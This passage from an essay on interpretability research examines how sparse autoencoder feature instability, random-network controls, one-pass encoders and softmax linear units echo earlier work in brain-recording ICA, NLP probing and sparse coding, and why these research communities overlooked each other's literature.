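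Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a very different result. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Because an SAE's features come in no particular order, the researchers used an algorithm to match them one-to-one across the two SAEs, maximizing the total similarity of the pairs. They matched the features once by their encoder directions and once by their dictionary directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold, an angle of about 46 degrees, is far above chance because random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular.

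The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

The earlier reports were not wrong, but they covered smaller SAEs trained with an absolute-value penalty. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a newer type that keeps only the k largest activations, and they found the older type more consistent, even at the same sparsity.

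In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which features reappear across runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to the average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in no more than 5%. Removing these unstable features did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Training for much longer reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. An absolute-value penalty almost eliminated unstable features, but it lowered the share of activation variance the SAE explained from 89% to 83%.

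These figures depend heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could.

Researchers who apply independent component analysis (ICA) to brain recordings had known about this kind of problem for two decades. Common ICA algorithms also start from random values and can end up with different components. In 2003 Johan Himberg and Aapo Hyvärinen published Icasso, a program that runs ICA many times, groups similar components from different runs, and gives each group a stability index:

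index = average similarity within the group − average similarity to components outside it

If the members of a group have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.10 to components outside the group, the group's index is 0.85. An index near 1 means that the component appears in almost every run.

Neuroscientists now use this check in many kinds of study. *Exploring Frequency-Dependent Brain Networks from Ongoing EEG Using Spatial ICA* describes 100 runs for each person's recording, and *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* tests four algorithms with between 10 and 100 runs each. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder* uses 20 runs and notes that earlier studies required an index above 0.8. But *Data‐driven MEG analysis to extract fMRI resting‐state networks* reports that results were still highly variable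 when the whole Icasso procedure was run four times.

Icasso applies to SAEs almost directly. Its index and Gerasimov's reappearance rate both measure how reliably a component reappears when the algorithm starts from a different initialization. The main difference is scale, since ICA studies usually deal with dozens of components and SAE studies with thousands. Neither Gerasimov and colleagues nor Paulo and Belrose cite Icasso. The oldest work in Paulo and Belrose's reference list is from 2018. Gerasimov's list goes back to 1933, but the 1933 entry is cited for a theorem about estimating probability distributions.

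Results on when a sparse code is unique fit the problem less well. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer considered data in which each point combines at most k elements of a dictionary. They required every set of 2k elements to be linearly independent, so that no two such combinations give the same point. They proved that, with enough suitable data, any other dictionary that describes the data equally sparsely must contain the same elements, apart from their order and scale.

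For a dictionary of m elements, the theorem requires k × C(m, k)² data points, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k active elements out of m. Three directions that appear one at a time need 9 points. A dictionary like Gerasimov's, with 16,384 elements of which 64 are active, would need about 10³⁶³. More fundamentally, the theorem concerns exact descriptions and does not show that training will find the right dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to training, because an SAE's loss has many local optima.

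The theory does help explain which features are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions all lay in one plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so those 20 features violate Hillar and Sommer's condition. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs agreed much better on the plane itself. GPT-2's unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and a similar region in every run. Within such a region, the old problem of rotated axes seems to return, although Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable feature.

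Uniqueness is also in doubt when dictionary elements are too similar. Barez and colleagues trace this condition to a 2008 paper by Karin Schnass and Pierre Vandergheynst, and think such similarity is probably unavoidable in language models. The results in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* fit this explanation. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a measure of crowding from a single SAE identified the stable one 81–86% of the time, while activation frequency did so 61% of the time.

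The theory was overlooked only briefly. *Position* (2025), which called on interpretability researchers to prioritize consistent features, came out four months after Paulo and Belrose's paper and cited identifiability research on both ICA and overcomplete dictionaries.

The late attention to seeds probably affected at least one result. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, so the matches would probably have been worse with different seeds. Someone used to Icasso might well have asked about seeds before matching the features. Balagansky later co-wrote the study of 96 SAEs. Nobody seems to have counted how many other published features would disappear under a new seed.

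### Readable features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether automated interpretability scores would fall if the network had learned nothing. These scores rate how well an explanation of a feature predicts the feature's activity.

They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, and on the models as they were before training. As a further control, they gave the trained models a fresh random vector for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. For each SAE, they scored the explanations of 100 features.

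In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. The random versions did score lower than the trained ones in the smallest models.

Random networks can score well because they still give different words different vectors. A random network turns the word "Tuesday" into an arbitrary vector, but the vector is similar every time. An SAE can learn a feature for it, and the explanation "the word Tuesday" will then predict almost perfectly when that feature activates. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured the entropy of the tokens that activated each feature. Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and higher for one that responds to more varied tokens. It rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in the random ones.

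NLP researchers had run into the same problem with probes. In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes could predict grammatical properties surprisingly well from a recurrent network with random weights, though not when the probes had little training data. In 2019, John Wieting and Douwe Kiela showed that random sentence encoders built on trained word vectors performed almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tasks.

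Also in 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this, called a control task. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "runs" always a 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. If a type of probe gets 97% of parts of speech right but also 92% of the arbitrary labels, memorisation could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang called the difference, here 5 percentage points, the probe's selectivity.

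The lesson also applies to SAEs, because passing a test that requires only recognising words is poor evidence that a network has learned anything more. The method needs some changes, since an SAE has no labels to predict. Heap's control with fresh vectors tests the same idea by instead removing the identity of each word, which makes the scores fall sharply.

Heap and colleagues credit the random control to a 2018 computer vision test of saliency maps, in which some maps looked much the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. They also cite Olshausen and Field's work on vision from the 1990s. Neither their introduction nor their related work section mentions the NLP baselines, even though NLP researchers had already described the problem that the control revealed.

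Some interpretability researchers had used the control. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer models and found that explanation scores distinguished the two. Researchers who knew the older NLP work would have had a reason to repeat the test on larger models.

The delay probably did little harm where researchers had also intervened on features, as Bricken's team did with the Arabic script feature. Claims supported only by explanation scores are less secure, but no one has shown how many of them fail.

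Checking several seeds also helps here. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 and found that few features were stable across seeds, even though the features' explanations could still score well. They call this a "dead-salmon" control, after a 2009 demonstration in which a dead salmon's scan appeared to show brain activity because of careless statistics.

### One pass or several

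The two-neuron layer has three directions, 120 degrees apart, for dog, night scene and snow. When dog and night scene are both present at strength 1, a single pass gives 0.5 for each and 0 for snow. The sparsest non-negative code gives the correct strengths, which are 1 for dog, 1 for night scene and 0 for snow.

A few more rounds of calculation close the gap. In each round, a feature's new value is its original reading plus half the current values of the other two features, with negative results set to zero. The dog rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, then to 0.875, and the error halves each round. The night scene takes the same values as the dog, and snow stays at 0.

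An encoder with learned weights can't avoid the problem in a single pass. Suppose it calculates the dog's strength as ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b). It has to return 1 for a dog alone, at (1, 0), for a dog at night, at (0.5, 0.87), and for a dog in snow, at (0.5, −0.87). The last two points differ only in x₂, so w₂ must be 0. The output then depends only on x₁, which is 1 at the first point and 0.5 at the other two, so w₁ must be 0 as well. That leaves b = 1, so the encoder returns 1 for every photograph, whether or not it contains a dog.

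In this example, one more layer is enough to recover the dog's exact strength whenever at most two of the three features are present. The formula is ReLU(x₁ + 0.58|x₂|), and a network can compute the absolute value with two ReLUs in the layer before. For a dog at strength 1 and a night scene at 0.4, the vector is (0.8, 0.35). The formula gives 1, while the single pass gave 0.8.

Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun turned this idea into a general method in 2010. They treated each round of a sparse coding algorithm as one layer of a network and trained the weights so that a few layers could replace many rounds. Their network matched the accuracy of a fast existing algorithm with about a tenth of the computation. It improved on the one-pass encoders that LeCun's group had been using since 2006, the same design that interpretability researchers later adopted.

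Charles O'Neill, Alim Gumran and David Klindt returned to the problem in 2024 in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, which *Position* cites. They used compressed sensing to prove that an SAE's encoder can fail to find the right sparse code even when a better method could find it. They also separated the encoder from the dictionary and tried stronger encoders, which found the codes more accurately with little extra computation. On language models, these encoders produced more interpretable features.

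The 2010 result applies fully to activation vectors, because the mathematics is the same as for patches of a photograph. But O'Neill's group added a proof and tests on language models. Klindt had worked on sparse coding since at least 2020, so the group very probably knew the older literature.

Interpretability researchers had accepted the gap partly on purpose. Bricken's team preferred a simple encoder because a stronger one might find features that the model cannot use. That worry is reasonable for the next layer, because it also makes only one pass over its input. It is less reasonable for the whole model, because a transformer usually has many more layers in which to separate overlapping features. No one has shown that the gap led to a wrong conclusion about a model.

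### Neurons that suppress one another

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing the network itself. In the transformer's MLP blocks, they replaced the usual nonlinear function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax exponentiates each neuron's value and divides it by the total. Multiplying each value by its softmax suppresses weak neurons when others are strong, so the values (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). A feature carried by one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), only drops to 3.8, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to 0.25 in each. Training therefore favors giving each feature its own neuron.

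The researchers compared models with and without the new function at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, and sampled 60 neurons from each model, 600 in total. Three of the researchers judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons that were interpretable rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. That difference is five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

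By itself, however, the new function made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, restored the performance. But when a spread-out feature is the only one present, this step makes it large again after the softmax has shrunk it. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found many more unrelated weak activations after the normalisation than before. Elhage and colleagues concluded that their method might make some features readable while hiding others. They later lost confidence in the interpretability measure too, because it covered only strong activations.

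Biologists call this kind of suppression lateral inhibition. In the 1950s Keffer Hartline and colleagues measured it in the eye of the horseshoe crab, where light on one receptor reduces the firing of its neighbours and so sharpens edges. Elhage and colleagues list lateral inhibition among the properties their function provides, and they also discuss sparse coding in neuroscience.

Hartline's work also contained no result for them to rediscover, since sharper edges in a crab's eye do not imply that each neuron in a language model will have one meaning. A closer precedent is a 2008 algorithm by Christopher Rozell, Bruno Olshausen and colleagues, in which neurons find a sparse code by inhibiting one another in proportion to how much their dictionary elements overlap. The overlap is −0.5 for directions 120 degrees apart, so the dog and night neurons boost each other, as they did in the repeated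 rounds above. The softmax instead suppresses the weaker neurons regardless of what they represent.

### A forgotten passage from 2021

Researchers can also forget ideas from their own field, and even from their own papers. Cammarata writes that recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one job and develops related ones from it, first appeared in a "forgotten subsection" of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which Cammarata co-wrote. The paper examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions.

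The closest match is a passage about "conjoined" neurons. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The words in each group share some letters, and each neuron also responded to other things related to those words.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* suggests several explanations. The neuron might be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart. The words might still be hard to distinguish in some cases, such as very large type. Superposition might make it efficient to combine them, or the overlap might be a coincidence. The group also checked 50 neurons by hand and found 38 interpretable, 9 polysemantic with understandable parts, and 3 that they could not interpret.

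The first explanation is close to the one Cammarata now favours, but in 2021 it was a guess, because nobody on the team had watched such neurons develop. Cammarata has since followed neurons through training, including the least readable ones in a retrained version of InceptionV1, and reports that they came to respond to features related to those they already detected. Cammarata did not have to rediscover the idea, but these observations give it some evidence.

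Meanwhile, most of the field had settled on superposition. Elhage and colleagues admitted in *Softmax Linear Units* that researchers often treated it as the default mainly because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives, and that evidence was scarce. If Cammarata is right about most neurons, the delay set the field back, because much of the work on SAEs assumed otherwise.

It is too early to tell. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. This fits the idea but does not show how the neurons came to be that way. The 23-model study by inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs but did not examine why certain concepts share a neuron.

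Olah's circle already knew the word-sense research by Sanjeev Arora's group that *Toy Models of Superposition* originally left out. The 2021 paper on CLIP had cited it, apparently for its account of topics in word vectors. In June 2022, *Softmax Linear Units* credited Arora's group with introducing ideas closely related to superposition, and Gabriel Goh with developing them. Many of the same people published *Toy Models of Superposition* three months later. The missing citation was therefore an oversight, and superposition was not an independent rediscovery.

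### Ranking the cases

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that research on vision networks followed much the same path as neuroscience, even though the neuroscience came first. Researchers found selective single units, then learned that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. However, almost any two fields that study networks of neurons will have similar histories if the description is general enough.

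Hu and colleagues also compare experiments that disable parts of a system. Briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region, the bird recovers. When researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components can likewise make up for some of the loss. The finch results are a good reason to be careful with such experiments, but they can't be used to predict how much a particular model will recover.

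The table therefore gives most weight to whether the earlier work contained something specific that the later researchers could have used and did not.

| Finding, from clear rediscovery to loose resemblance | Earlier work | Did it apply? | Did the later work cite it? | Cost of the delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features depend on the seed | Icasso, 2003; uniqueness theorem, 2011 | Icasso almost directly, the theorem only in part | Not in the two main seed studies | Probably one misleading comparison between layers | Clear rediscovery of a practice |
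| Random networks give readable features | Random encoders and control tasks, 2018–2019 | Yes, with a different test | Not in the introduction or related work | None demonstrated | Mostly a rediscovery, by way of computer vision |
| One-pass encoders miss sparse codes | Gregor and LeCun, 2010 | Yes | Not checked | None demonstrated; some researchers accepted the gap on purpose | Extension of a known result |
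| Neurons grow offshoots from one job | Passage on conjoined neurons, 2021 | Yes, as a conjecture | Yes | Unknown, possibly large | Revival by one of the original authors |
| Softmax linear units make more neurons readable | Lateral inhibition, 1950s | Only as an analogy | Named in the text | None | Loose resemblance |

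## Why did these communities read so little of each other's work?

John Hewitt and Percy Liang published their control tasks for probes in 2019, six years before Heap and colleagues found that explanation scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) needed a similar check. The 2019 paper was free to download, so lack of access does not explain why it went unmentioned. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history gives the fullest account of how the two groups came to overlook each other's work. Both come from NLP interpretability, so they are not neutral, though they are unusually generous to the mechanistic interpretability community.

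### From saliency maps to language models

In 2020, most interpretability research in machine learning concerned image classifiers, and the usual tool was the saliency map, which highlights influential pixels. Many researchers had begun to distrust these maps. Chris Olah later recalled that a senior colleague at Google Brain had been so put off by them that he declared "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" for an approach that was new in computer vision, to persuade such people to reconsider.

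NLP researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps. They mostly studied probes, attention patterns, individual neurons and the geometry of word vectors, and they often tested their findings by intervening on the network. So when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, the contrast with saliency maps that had justified the name "mechanistic interpretability" no longer applied. Some of the group's results were still new. For example, NLP researchers had described individual attention heads, but Olah's group showed how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after ABABA. Saphra and Wiegreffe nevertheless regard the group's goals and methods as a direct continuation of the existing field, and call the separation a historical accident.

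Until mid-2023, the new community shared most of its research on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing because they feared that the findings would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many new members came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. From 2021, many joined through MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and could do good work without ever having attended an NLP conference.

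The word "mechanistic" gradually came to describe people as much as methods. In his 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from other interpretability research, partly because of its culture and research taste. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, suspected that the distinction mainly reflected authors' social networks. In their history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by the lead authors' background and contacts. This makes the history a poor measure of how separate the groups were, because people with few contacts in the other group are easiest to classify.

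In 2023, the NLP researchers who had noticed the new work began to complain publicly. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, wrote that a paper on reading and controlling language models' representations did not engage with about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Shauli Ravfogel said that a post had left out much of the previous work and that this was "not atypical". Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". An anonymous account urged Anthropic to ground its research in compressed sensing, although *Toy Models of Superposition* had already discussed it in 2022.

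These complaints show that people were frustrated, and some identify actual precedents. But they are weak evidence of how often such omissions happened, because Saphra and Wiegreffe quote about half a dozen posts and do not count the papers that cited NLP research properly.

### Casper's charge and the answers to it

Stephen Casper, who had argued that superposition was largely "entanglement" under a new name, criticised his own community more broadly in 2023 for being insular. He wrote that most interpretability research in AI safety came from a few places whose members knew one another and favoured a few approaches. He had often heard them advise junior researchers to spend little time on the literature and start projects instead. Some of them used "traditional interpretability" as a slightly dismissive name for everyone else's work.

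Casper pointed to a 2022 survey he co-wrote, which covered more than 300 works. Only 1 of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and the safety community accounted for a significant part of the research in only 4. This shows that there was plenty to read elsewhere, but not how much of it anyone had read. The numbers also depend on how the survey divides the subject, and a significant part in 4 of 21 subsections is respectable for a small, young community.

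Casper's examples of reinvention are uneven. One concerned a 2022 method for telling from a language model's activations whether its statements are true. The paper called its classifier a "probe" but, according to Casper, did not engage with the literature on probes, which already included versions that needed no labels. Readers can check this specific precedent. Casper also argued that explaining a circuit is much like program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a given specification. That comparison may indicate how hard circuit analysis will be, but it does not identify an earlier result that circuit researchers rediscovered.

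Casper softened the charge in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Filan objected that the papers on superposition and softmax linear units already mentioned disentanglement and lateral inhibition, and Casper agreed that their authors probably knew about the earlier work. He was concerned that readers in the community might treat softmax linear units as a standalone technique and hear little about other ways researchers had tried to reduce entanglement in the 2010s.

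He also said this had happened to him. Nobody can read all of machine learning, and anyone who follows the safety literature mostly sees what other safety researchers are discussing. He acknowledged that separate vocabularies can be useful. Turing machines and the lambda calculus turned out to be equivalent descriptions of computation, but researchers arguably learned more from studying both than they would have from studying one.

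When Filan asked which outside work deserved more attention, Casper said he did not have a very good answer. He named research on generating inputs that expose a network's flaws. He also mentioned a list he had made of 21 or 22 papers with results engineers could use, which he called subjective and incomplete. Most of the papers were by people outside the safety community.

The softened charge is more plausible than the original, but it also means that better reference lists solve only part of the problem. *Towards Monosemanticity* credits much more prior work than the 2020 essay on circuits did, but a newcomer who learns about SAEs from a colleague or a tutorial may never read its related-work section.

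According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many academic NLP researchers also did not know that a second community was growing on the forums, and forum members may have taken the researchers' absence for a lack of interest. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also say the NLP community was mostly unaware of mechanistic research at first. Neither paper gives a figure for how many researchers were unaware, so the only evidence here is the accounts of people who follow the field.

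### Comparing the possible causes

Researchers could have missed each other's work because of differences in vocabulary, venues, data or purpose, because they were in a hurry, or because science rewards novelty. No one seems to have tested these explanations against one another, but they predict different patterns of missing citations, so they can be compared roughly with the known cases.

If vocabulary were the main barrier, people would find earlier work that used their own words and miss the rest. Some cases do fit this pattern. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established method in neuroscience. A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and neuroscientists train a classifier to predict what a person is looking at from the activity in many of them. A probe is the same kind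 of classifier, trained on artificial neurons instead of voxels. A search for either name could easily miss the literature that uses the other.

But researchers also missed work that used the same words. The 2022 paper on truthfulness called its classifier a probe. The word-sense paper that *Toy Models of Superposition* originally did not cite had also used the term "superposition". Representational similarity analysis, a method for comparing patterns of activity, kept its name when it moved from brains to artificial networks. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who introduced it in 2008, co-wrote a 2020 paper that used it on artificial networks. Shared vocabulary helps, but having someone who knows both fields seems to help more.

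If separate venues were the cause, both sides would have missed each other's work, and the gap would have narrowed once they published in the same places. This explanation fits the NLP researchers well, since few of them had a reason to look at LessWrong. It is less convincing for the forum researchers, who could find conference papers with an ordinary search. Until 2024, the main NLP association, the ACL, also restricted when authors could post drafts of papers under review. This discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting to its conferences, and Michael Saxon complained that it put early-career NLP researchers at a disadvantage. But the rule cannot explain much of the missing reading, because it delayed drafts by months and the overlooked work on probes was several years old.

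Before 2021, one group studied images and the other text, which explains why they read so little of each other's work. This difference should have mattered much less once both groups began studying language models, but the public complaints came after that. Data were a bigger obstacle between other fields. Disentanglement researchers usually needed images whose true factors they knew, and nobody has a list of the true factors behind ordinary text.

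Sometimes researchers had good reason to ignore a paper because its method didn't suit the networks they studied. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey suggests that interpretability researchers may have overlooked a 2013 paper by David Sussillo and Omri Barak on how recurrent networks work. The paper's method finds a network's fixed points, which are states that its update rule leaves unchanged, and studies how the network behaves near them. A reader replied that this only works for recurrent systems. An image classifier normally applies each layer once, so it has no repeated update to analyse. Sharkey accepted the point, though he still thought the approach had a lot in common with mechanistic work.

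Differing aims were more of a barrier for disentanglement than for the other fields. As *From Isolation to Entanglement* explains, disentanglement researchers try to learn a good representation from scratch, whereas interpretability researchers try to find a simpler description of a network that is already trained. But differing aims do not seem to have been the main barrier overall, because complaints about unread work were loudest between NLP and mechanistic interpretability, which had very similar aims.

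Work with a different purpose can still be useful. *From Isolation to Entanglement* takes scores from disentanglement research and applies them to SAEs trained on the activations of two small language models. The researchers generated sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For each SAE feature i, they calculated

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ

where Rᵢⱼ is the share of the feature's predictive importance that goes to concept j. With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, a feature that matters only for tense scores 1, and one that matters equally for all four scores 0. A similar score, called completeness, measures whether a concept depends on a single feature.

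The SAE features scored well on disentanglement (D), so most of them each tracked a single concept. Completeness was low, and it generally took about ten features to capture a concept as well as possible. Adjusting the best feature for one concept often changed other concepts too. So a metric from the 2010s and early 2020s could be used on a language model almost unchanged, but a high score did not guarantee precise control. Researchers could have found the metric in the older papers, but they still needed an experiment on trained language models to learn about its limits for control.

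Speed explains a wider range of cases. People working in a hurry would be expected to overlook work by colleagues as well as strangers, and to credit more of it in later versions of their papers. Researchers did forget their colleagues' passage on conjoined neurons, and *Toy Models of Superposition* did credit more earlier work in its revised references.

Which papers a hurried researcher misses probably depends on their colleagues and on introductory guides, and those guides often left out everything before 2021. This combination of haste and a narrow starting point fits the known cases better than any other explanation. It also explains why links between fields often depended on one person, such as Gabriel Goh for word senses or Bruno Olshausen for sparse coding. But the evidence is only a few dozen papers and some recollections, and critics chose many of the cases because they involved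 an omission.

*Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, two of the most prominent papers, both state openly that their central ideas had precedents. This does not fit well with the reward for novelty being the main cause, because researchers would then play down earlier work they knew about. The reward may still have had a less deliberate effect, since a researcher who gains little from finding a precedent may not look very hard, but there is no direct evidence of that here.

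There is better evidence that rewards affected what people called their work, and in this case they brought the communities closer, at least in name. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech reported in 2024 that when he asked incoming PhD students which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly answered "mechanistic interpretability". Charities connected with effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this popularity and funding partly explain why NLP researchers began using the label.

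### Why the other fields did not look either

Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited almost all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and the early study of neural networks. Researchers look for the inputs that most excite a neuron, essentially as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with cells in the visual system in 1959. Switching off part of a network resembles cooling part of a brain to silence it. Yet Sharkey was surprised that so few neuroscientists had taken up the mechanistic study of large artificial networks. He credited the early interpretability researchers with seeing a field where few others did.

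One likely reason is that neuroscientists want to explain brains, and a finding about a language model may not apply to the cortex. Sharkey notes that the strength of a synapse, the biological counterpart of a weight, is much harder to measure than a neuron's activity, so neuroscientists mostly study activity. A method that relies on a network's weights would also be of little use to them.

The resemblance may also look weaker to neuroscientists. A commenter with a neuroscience background replied to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the inherited ideas mostly date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when psychology, neuroscience and AI were less separate. The commenter was unsure how much computational neuroscience had contributed since then. Disabling a part to see what happens is also common to nearly every experimental science. Sharkey himself doubted that reading more neuroscience would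 have saved interpretability researchers "a huge amount of time", and thought that interpretability had since overtaken neuroscience as a source of relevant ideas.

Nobody seems to have asked disentanglement researchers why they paid little attention to mechanistic work, but their papers suggest an answer. After the 2018 study of 12,600 models, their main problem was to find assumptions or extra information that would make the factors identifiable. The early essays on circuits were detailed case studies of single networks, with no theorems and no known factors to score an answer against. Someone trying to prove an identifiability result would have found little in them to build on. This began to change with SAEs, because whether a learned dictionary is unique is a problem identifiability researchers know well.

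### Where things stood in 2026

The institutional separation was much smaller by 2026. Mechanistic interpretability workshops took place at two leading machine learning conferences, ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that the NeurIPS workshop attracted over 600 people. The call for papers from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) promised "an expansive view" of what could further the field. The third workshop was planned for ICML in Seoul in July 2026. Its announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, welcomed papers that the main conference had already accepted, so authors could present at the workshop without giving up a formal publication.

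Exchange also went in the other direction. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, with speakers from that community. Its *Accepted Papers* for 2025 lists, among the full papers, a benchmark that tests SAEs on pairs of contrasting stories. Some NLP researchers who had complained that mechanistic interpretability researchers didn't read their work could now review papers from that community.

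Peer-reviewed publication has also become more common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review that appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, including Casper. In an overview of methods, Barez and colleagues, who come from both the NLP and safety communities, use different colours for formally published work and research that has not been peer reviewed.

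Sources disagree about how widely the term "mechanistic interpretability" has spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that people were using it for interpretability research in general, and Barez and colleagues describe once-scattered communities as increasingly converging under it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote in 2025 that academics had not broadly adopted it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still associates the field strongly with Anthropic and the AI safety and effective altruism communities, but notes that academic labs increasingly work on it. These accounts may concern different academics, since people who study the insides of language models have more reason to use the term than those who build explanations for medical or financial software.

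Sharing venues has not yet led these communities to read the same work. In late 2026, much of the argument about neurons still took place in essays and forum posts, some of them pseudonymous, as it might have in 2022. Convergence with NLP also does little to build connections with more distant fields. The 2026 study of 96 SAEs came out after all these workshops had begun, but it did not cite Icasso, its counterpart in brain research.

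## How could alignment researchers find earlier results in time?

Icasso would have been useful to the team that trained 96 SAEs, but it belongs to the literature on brain recordings. Searching an unfamiliar literature takes time and may turn up nothing, so researchers have to decide which earlier results are worth looking for and how to look for them.

### Which rediscoveries are worth preventing

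When Casper complained in 2023 that his community was renaming and reinventing old ideas, some readers replied that doing so can be useful. One cited *Nothing new productive reframing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its main example is that Lagrange and Hamilton restated Newton's mechanics without changing its content, and physicists later built quantum mechanics on the restated versions. According to the post, nobody sees all the consequences of what they already know, and a new formulation can make some of them easier to find. A physicist commented that one of their papers had 200 citations, though it contained almost nothing people didn't know in 1900.

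A good name can also help. *Sometimes the Name Is the Contribution* defends papers that mainly name and package existing ideas. A reader of that post gave the example of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who thought that a story about dining philosophers had made another problem famous. He therefore presented his own problem, about unreliable computers, as a story about Byzantine generals.

Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but didn't think it had been in this case. He thought the separate vocabulary had confused people, himself included, and kept them away from useful methods. Another reader replied that groups often work on the same topic under different names, but that they duplicate each other's technical work far less often. The reader asked for a specific claim presented as new, alongside the earlier paper that already contained it. That is a reasonable request,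 and of the five cases compared earlier, only seed dependence and readable features in random networks come close to meeting it.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave a more general defence of duplicated work in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He argued that funders worried too much about several scientists working on the same problem. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how few scientists would have been enough. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of solving a problem. One team will probably fail, but with three teams there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. A tenth team adds only about one percentage point. Merton wanted to know at what point another attempt stops being worthwhile. He conceded that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems.

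He also thought that rediscovery could rescue a result. A published finding can get lost among everything else scientists publish and go unnoticed until somebody finds it again. Heap and colleagues may have rescued the random-network control this way, since many people who train SAEs would never have read a 2019 paper on probes.

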